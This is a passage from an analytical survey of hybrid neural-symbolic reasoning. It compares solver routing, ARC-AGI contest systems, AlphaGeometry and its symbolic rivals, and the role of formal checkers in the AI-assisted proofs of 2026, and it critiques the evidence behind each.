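The fourth row shows that access to solvers does not ensure that a model uses them well. The model had the same solvers as the router but had to decide for itself when to call one. On logic questions it often did not call the logic engine, and on algebra it often wrote the call incorrectly. To use a solver well, a model must recognise that a problem has the right form, pick the solver that fits, and pass on the problem in a form the solver accepts. It can fail at any of these steps even when the solver would have returned the right answer. GPT-4 had the same trouble with scrambled alphabets, when it assumed a spacing that it could have measured by running code.

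However, the 40-point gap between the router and the model with tools overstates the value of routing. More than half of it comes from word problems, where the router let Phi-4-mini write up to 512 tokens of reasoning, while the model with tools had to produce a single call. When both are limited to short answers, the gap is 19 points. Similarly, the version that wrote programs did almost as well as the router except on logic, where it had to write the inference procedure in Python while the router had a ready-made engine.

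Choosing the solver may also be easier than writing formulas for it. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a system in which a language model picks one of several solvers for each problem. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 picked correctly 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o (98.0%), but solved far fewer problems because it often wrote formulas that the solver could not read. Training on examples of the notation improved small models considerably.

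Sadhu and colleagues took their questions from three published collections. Each of the four types had its own style, which made the types unusually easy to tell apart. Hand-written rules also sorted the questions perfectly, and the system using those rules scored 99.0%, slightly more than the system with the learned router. There were 25 questions of each type, so a perfect score on one type is also compatible with a true success rate of about 87%.

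A real question can need both a rule and a calculation, but the router has to send it to one place. For example, a customer might ask what Ann would pay for a $40 kettle if she is a member and all members get 10% off. The logic engine also reads only simple sentences in the style of its source collection, so a correctly routed question could still fail if someone phrased it differently.

Larger models would gain less from such a router because they rarely get short sums or simple equations wrong. They would still benefit on very long sums or large puzzles, but the router would then have to judge how hard a problem is for the model, and the order of commands, numbers and operators indicates little about that difficulty. The benefit is clearer on a device as small as the Raspberry Pi, where the solvers answered in 1 to 11 milliseconds and Phi-4-mini took more than two minutes on a word problem.

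## Results from puzzle contests and mathematics

Experiments on solvers mostly compare versions of one system on problems that the researchers chose. Contests and unsolved problems show how far the best complete systems can get, but they show much less about why a system succeeded, because competing systems differ in their language models, training and computing power as well as in how they combine analogy with rules.

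### Two ways to solve a grid puzzle

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle sets that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and a hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce its partner exactly. People find the puzzles fairly easy, and each one in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

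Suppose that in all three pairs the first grid has a red shape on the left and a green shape on the right, and the second grid is the same except that the red shape is blue. One approach, called induction, is to write a program for the rule, such as "turn every red cell blue". If the program turns the first grid into the second in all three pairs, the system runs it on the new grid. In the other approach, transduction, a neural network predicts the cells of the answer directly from the pairs and the new grid, without stating a rule. Developers often train the network a little further on the puzzle's own pairs before it answers, which they call test-time training.

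Direct prediction is close to analogical inference, with the pairs as sources and the new grid as the target. Writing a program is a form of propose-and-check, with the pairs used to check the program. This check is imperfect, because "turn the leftmost shape blue" also reproduces all three pairs. If the new grid has its red shape on the right, the two programs give different answers, and the pairs don't show which is correct.

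In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how much the two approaches differ in the puzzles they solve. They trained one set of networks to write programs and another to predict grids directly. Both sets had the same design and training problems, so differences in their results should come from the approach. The program writers did better on puzzles that needed precise calculation or several concepts at once, while the direct predictors did better on those that depended on fuzzier perception. Together, the two approaches came close to human performance on the first version of ARC-AGI.

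That is good evidence that the two approaches have different strengths, at least for networks of that size. It also suggests a simple way to combine them, which is to use the program when one fits all the pairs and the direct prediction otherwise. Fitting the pairs is a real test of a program, though a weaker one than a sound solver would provide.

### Contest scores from 2020 to 2026

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Solvers of this type dominated for three more years. In 2024, test-time training raised the best score on the same hidden set to 53.5%.

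ARC-AGI-2 was much harder, and direct prediction won its first contest as well. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the 120 private puzzles that decide the prizes. According to NVIDIA, where the team worked, step-by-step reasoning by a large language model would not fit within the contest's time limit. The team instead used large models beforehand to generate practice puzzles, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model that only had to recognise patterns and adapt to each new puzzle.

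Entrants who tried to write programs that year mostly failed. Barbadillo (2025) built a system that searched for programs and trained itself on the results. It solved none of the private puzzles, and Barbadillo's best score came from adapting the previous year's direct predictor. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that three months of work on program writing ended with a score of 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120.

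A year later, program writing was near the top. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly improves candidate programs. The method doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models. It scored 34% with open-weight models and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that 61-point gap comes from the choice of model, which a contest ranking would not show.

Frieder's system, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest. Several copies of a language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, making it about 40 times the size of NVARC's, and Frieder had to compress it heavily to fit the contest's hardware. Frieder credits the result to the combination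 of many design and training choices, so the improvement over NVARC's score does not isolate the effect of writing programs.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set and that three other teams also passed 85%. These are high scores for systems that run without internet access and, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), have only four mid-range graphics processors and twelve hours for 240 puzzles. Within those limits, an open model with 27 billion parameters can write about 62,000 tokens per test grid. Outside the contest, Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on a single puzzle from the easier first version.

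Spending affects the scores of commercial models in the same way. Chollet and colleagues checked a system by the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers using feedback. The system raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Part of the gain may come from the feedback and part from the 38-fold increase in budget. Separating the two effects would take a third run, with $31 per puzzle spent on fresh attempts without feedback.

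### AlexNot and its neural partner

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it to find out how far purely symbolic methods could get. For each puzzle, it looks for the program that best compresses the pairs, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. Preferring short programs is one way to choose among rules that fit equally well. An evolutionary search produces the candidates, guided by hand-written pattern matchers for basic concepts. AlexNot keeps a range of plausible programs instead of a single best one, and people can read every step.

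AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of its 120 puzzles, and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods do better together than either does alone.

That depends on what NVARC scores by itself on the same leaderboard. NVIDIA described NVARC's 24.03% as a public leaderboard score, but Chollet and colleagues list it as the score on the private set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the public standings during the contest use a different set of 120 puzzles, called the semi-private set. So the 31.53% and the 24.03% almost certainly come from different puzzles.

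| System | How it answers | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlexNot** | Programs, no neural network | 13.33% | Public |
| **NVARC** | Direct prediction | 24.03% | Private |
| **AlexNot with NVARC** | Both | 31.53% | Semi-private |
| **Frieder's agents** | Programs written by a language model | 87.22% | Semi-private |

The pair scored 7.5 points higher than NVARC, a difference of about nine puzzles. For two separate samples of 120 puzzles, that is only about 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily reflect which puzzles happened to be in each set. But a gain of roughly this size would also be expected if the two systems' failures were unrelated. NVARC at 24.03% and AlexNot at 13.33% would then solve about 34% between them, provided the pair always submitted the right answer when either system found it. This is easier with two attempts per grid, because the pair can submit one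 answer from each system.

AlexNot's score may also be slightly inflated, since anyone can study the public puzzles while designing a program. The claim that AlexNot helped NVARC is still plausible, but running NVARC alone on the semi-private set would settle the question.

AlexNot is much more convincing as evidence about cost than as evidence that a strong system needs a symbolic partner. It did about as well on the public puzzles as the third-placed team of 2025 did on the private ones (12.64%), at less than a five-thousandth of the top entry's cost of $0.20 per puzzle. But a partner that solves 13% of puzzles can add very little to a system that already solves 91%, unless it solves the few that the system misses.

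### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take when they first play the game.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, tested a hybrid called Schema on these games. A harness is the software around a model that decides what the model sees and what happens to its output. Schema works like this:

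1. The language model turns the raw grid into objects, properties and relations.
2. It writes an executable program for how each action changes them.
3. The harness compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model corrects the program where they differ.
4. The model plans its moves by running the program.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. Few comparisons in this field show such a large gain from a hybrid system. Schema's score is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran at a higher effort setting any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

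Memory may explain a good part of the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise a long history. Tripling 13.33% gives about 40%, so if the same settings had that effect here, they would account for about a third of Schema's gain without any written program. Zeng and colleagues' design also keeps a full history, and their headline scores don't separate the effect of the history from that of the program.

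Newer models did well without such a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% in September for OpenAI's next model under the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Faisal reports these scores from December:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
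| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 81.2% | not given |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's adapter lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Claude leads under the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapters, so even the ranking depends on software outside the model. At least for these games, Minsky seems to have been right that extra short-term memory would be easy to supply.

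### AlphaGeometry

Olympiad geometry shows much more clearly what each part of a hybrid does, because researchers removed the parts one at a time. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine that derives facts from a diagram with a language model that suggests additions to the diagram.

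A simple example of why the additions matter is the proof that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB equals AC.

1. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts, and doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with D in the diagram. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match, and the angles at B and C are equal.

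If the engine still had not reached the goal, the model would have suggested another point. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and finding a useful one is the hard part of many olympiad problems. The engine makes every deduction, so a useless point cannot lead to a false proof. A bad analogy could not lead to one in Kling's ZORBA either.

Trinh and colleagues trained the language model without any human proofs. They generated random diagrams, ran the engine on each, and traced each derived fact back to the steps it needed. When a proof used a point that the fact did not mention, that point became an example of a helpful addition. This gave them about 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used added points.

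They tested the system on 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads:

| System | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| **Earlier rule engine** | 7 |
| **Wu's method, the best earlier program** | 10 |
| **AlphaGeometry's engine alone** | 14 |
| **The engine with GPT-4 suggesting points** | 15 |
| **The engine with hand-written heuristics for adding points** | 18 |
| **AlphaGeometry with a fifth of its training data** | 21 |
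| **AlphaGeometry** | 25 |

AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems, while an average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. Its engine alone solved 14, half of them because of added algebra for chasing angles, ratios and distances, and the trained language model added another 11. GPT-4, a far larger model, added only one problem to the engine's total, so a hybrid's success depends on whether its proposer has learned which suggestions help that particular engine. AlphaGeometry also solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its usual search effort, so its advantage over heuristics for adding points did not come only from trying more points.

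### Symbolic rivals in geometry

Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and tests algebraically whether the conclusion follows. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it in *Wu's Method Can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists* and found that it solved 15 of the 30 problems, not the 10 reported earlier. Combined with the older kind of rule engine and algebra for chasing angles and distances, it solved 21 on an ordinary laptop, with five minutes per problem and no neural network. So a large part of AlphaGeometry's lead over earlier symbolic programs came from a weak baseline.

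The comparison also showed that the methods fail on different problems. Wu's method solved two of the five that AlphaGeometry had missed, which raised the combined total to 27. The gain came from adding a second symbolic method, based on algebra, to AlphaGeometry's symbolic and neural ones.

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept the design in which one component suggests points to add and an engine does the deduction, but replaced the language model with hand-written heuristics. Their program solved 28 of the 30 problems on ordinary processors. Even adding points at random was enough to reach the level of a silver medallist.

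For these 30 problems, a neural network was a good way to find useful points, but not the only one. The fast engine mattered more, because a system that can test each suggestion quickly can try many poor ones. However, the 30 problems had been public for almost two years when Duan and colleagues published, and people who write heuristics can learn from a test set even if their program does not.

The neural approach improved as well. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that the new version solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 27 for the original and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. They improved the language model, the engine and the search, and extended the formal language. The original language could express only 66% of the olympiad's geometry problems, and a better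 engine or model could not have helped with the rest. The extended language can express 88%.

All of these programs work in a narrow field with an unusually strong engine. The geometry experiment with retrieved analogues used easier problems and general-purpose models, and both examples of similar proofs and a checker helped a lot. Neither result is much evidence about mathematics where no engine can derive most of the consequences by itself.

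### Whether a checker guided the proofs of 2026

Proofs in other branches of mathematics need a more general checker, usually Lean. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that companies are interested because general intelligence needs both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics. A hybrid system makes the discovery if the checker gives feedback during the search, but if the checker only examines a finished proof, a language model makes the discovery and the checker verifies it.

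AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, clearly belongs to the first kind. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds a proof in Lean step by step. After each step, Lean either rejects the step or returns what remains to be proved, and a neural network uses this to decide which branch to explore. AlphaProof also learned from millions of practice problems, with Lean checking which attempts had succeeded, so both its search and its training depended on Lean. It solved three problems from the 2024 olympiad after people had translated them into Lean, and together with AlphaGeometry 2 it reached silver-medal standard.

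A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard without a formal checker. They wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and people graded them. This shows that a strong result in mathematics need not come from a hybrid, but not that checkers are useless, because much else had changed in the models that year.

For the major results of 2026, the evidence for a checker's certificate is better than the evidence for its part in the search.

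**Navier–Stokes.** In September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026), in *Why Would You Ruin Your Career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it. The agents may also have used an automatic checker to decide which partial results to share, which would be sensible with so many working at once. This is a guess, however, and the final proof would look the same either way. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team cited the result as a case of AI working exhaustively through a problem once somebody had formalised it. That description fits a search guided by a checker, but it comes from the organisers of a puzzle contest, not from OpenAI.

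The origin of the idea is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the insight came from people rather than from the agents or a checker.

In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as scheduling, where finding the best answer is too slow and people settle for an approximation. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is as hard as finding the best answer. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the release included a formal version for Lean. A developer can produce a formal version by searching in Lean or by translating a finished argument, so its existence does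 not show how the system found the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson's readers that the proof invents a completely new construction. The system therefore probably did not copy the plan of a similar proof, though it could still have borrowed ideas from more distant ones.

**Aaronson–Ambainis.** In November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. The proof has a certificate from Lean, and Aaronson reports that experts have also read and understood it, so its correctness doesn't rest on the checker alone. We can't tell from the certificate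 or the running time whether Lean rejected any false steps along the way.

All three proofs are therefore correct, but none can yet count as a clear success for either hybrid systems or language models working alone. The developers' search records or a second run without the checker would settle the question.

Some results come closer to AlphaProof's method. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that in May settled nine problems posed by Paul Erdős and wrote full proofs in Lean. If Nexus searches as the original AlphaProof did, its discoveries are the work of a hybrid, but its name and Lean proofs are only suggestive evidence that it does.

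Whatever part a checker plays in the search, it is more useful here than it is for a refund policy. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but a theorem usually has one short statement, which many experts will read. The proof may run to thousands of lines that nobody has to read. The statement needs careful reading because Lean would accept different theorems under the same name. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in November that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, and Lean would accept either theorem as "Navier–Stokes".

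It is also hard to tell from successful proofs how often a system fails. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost less than $2,000 at list prices, and that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. If one attempt in ten succeeded, each proof would cost up to $20,000 once the failures were counted. Quanta Magazine describes a February challenge, First Proof, that avoided this problem by giving every entrant the same ten research questions and one week, so that failures counted too. Running one model on such a list with and without Lean would measure what the checker contributes to discovery.
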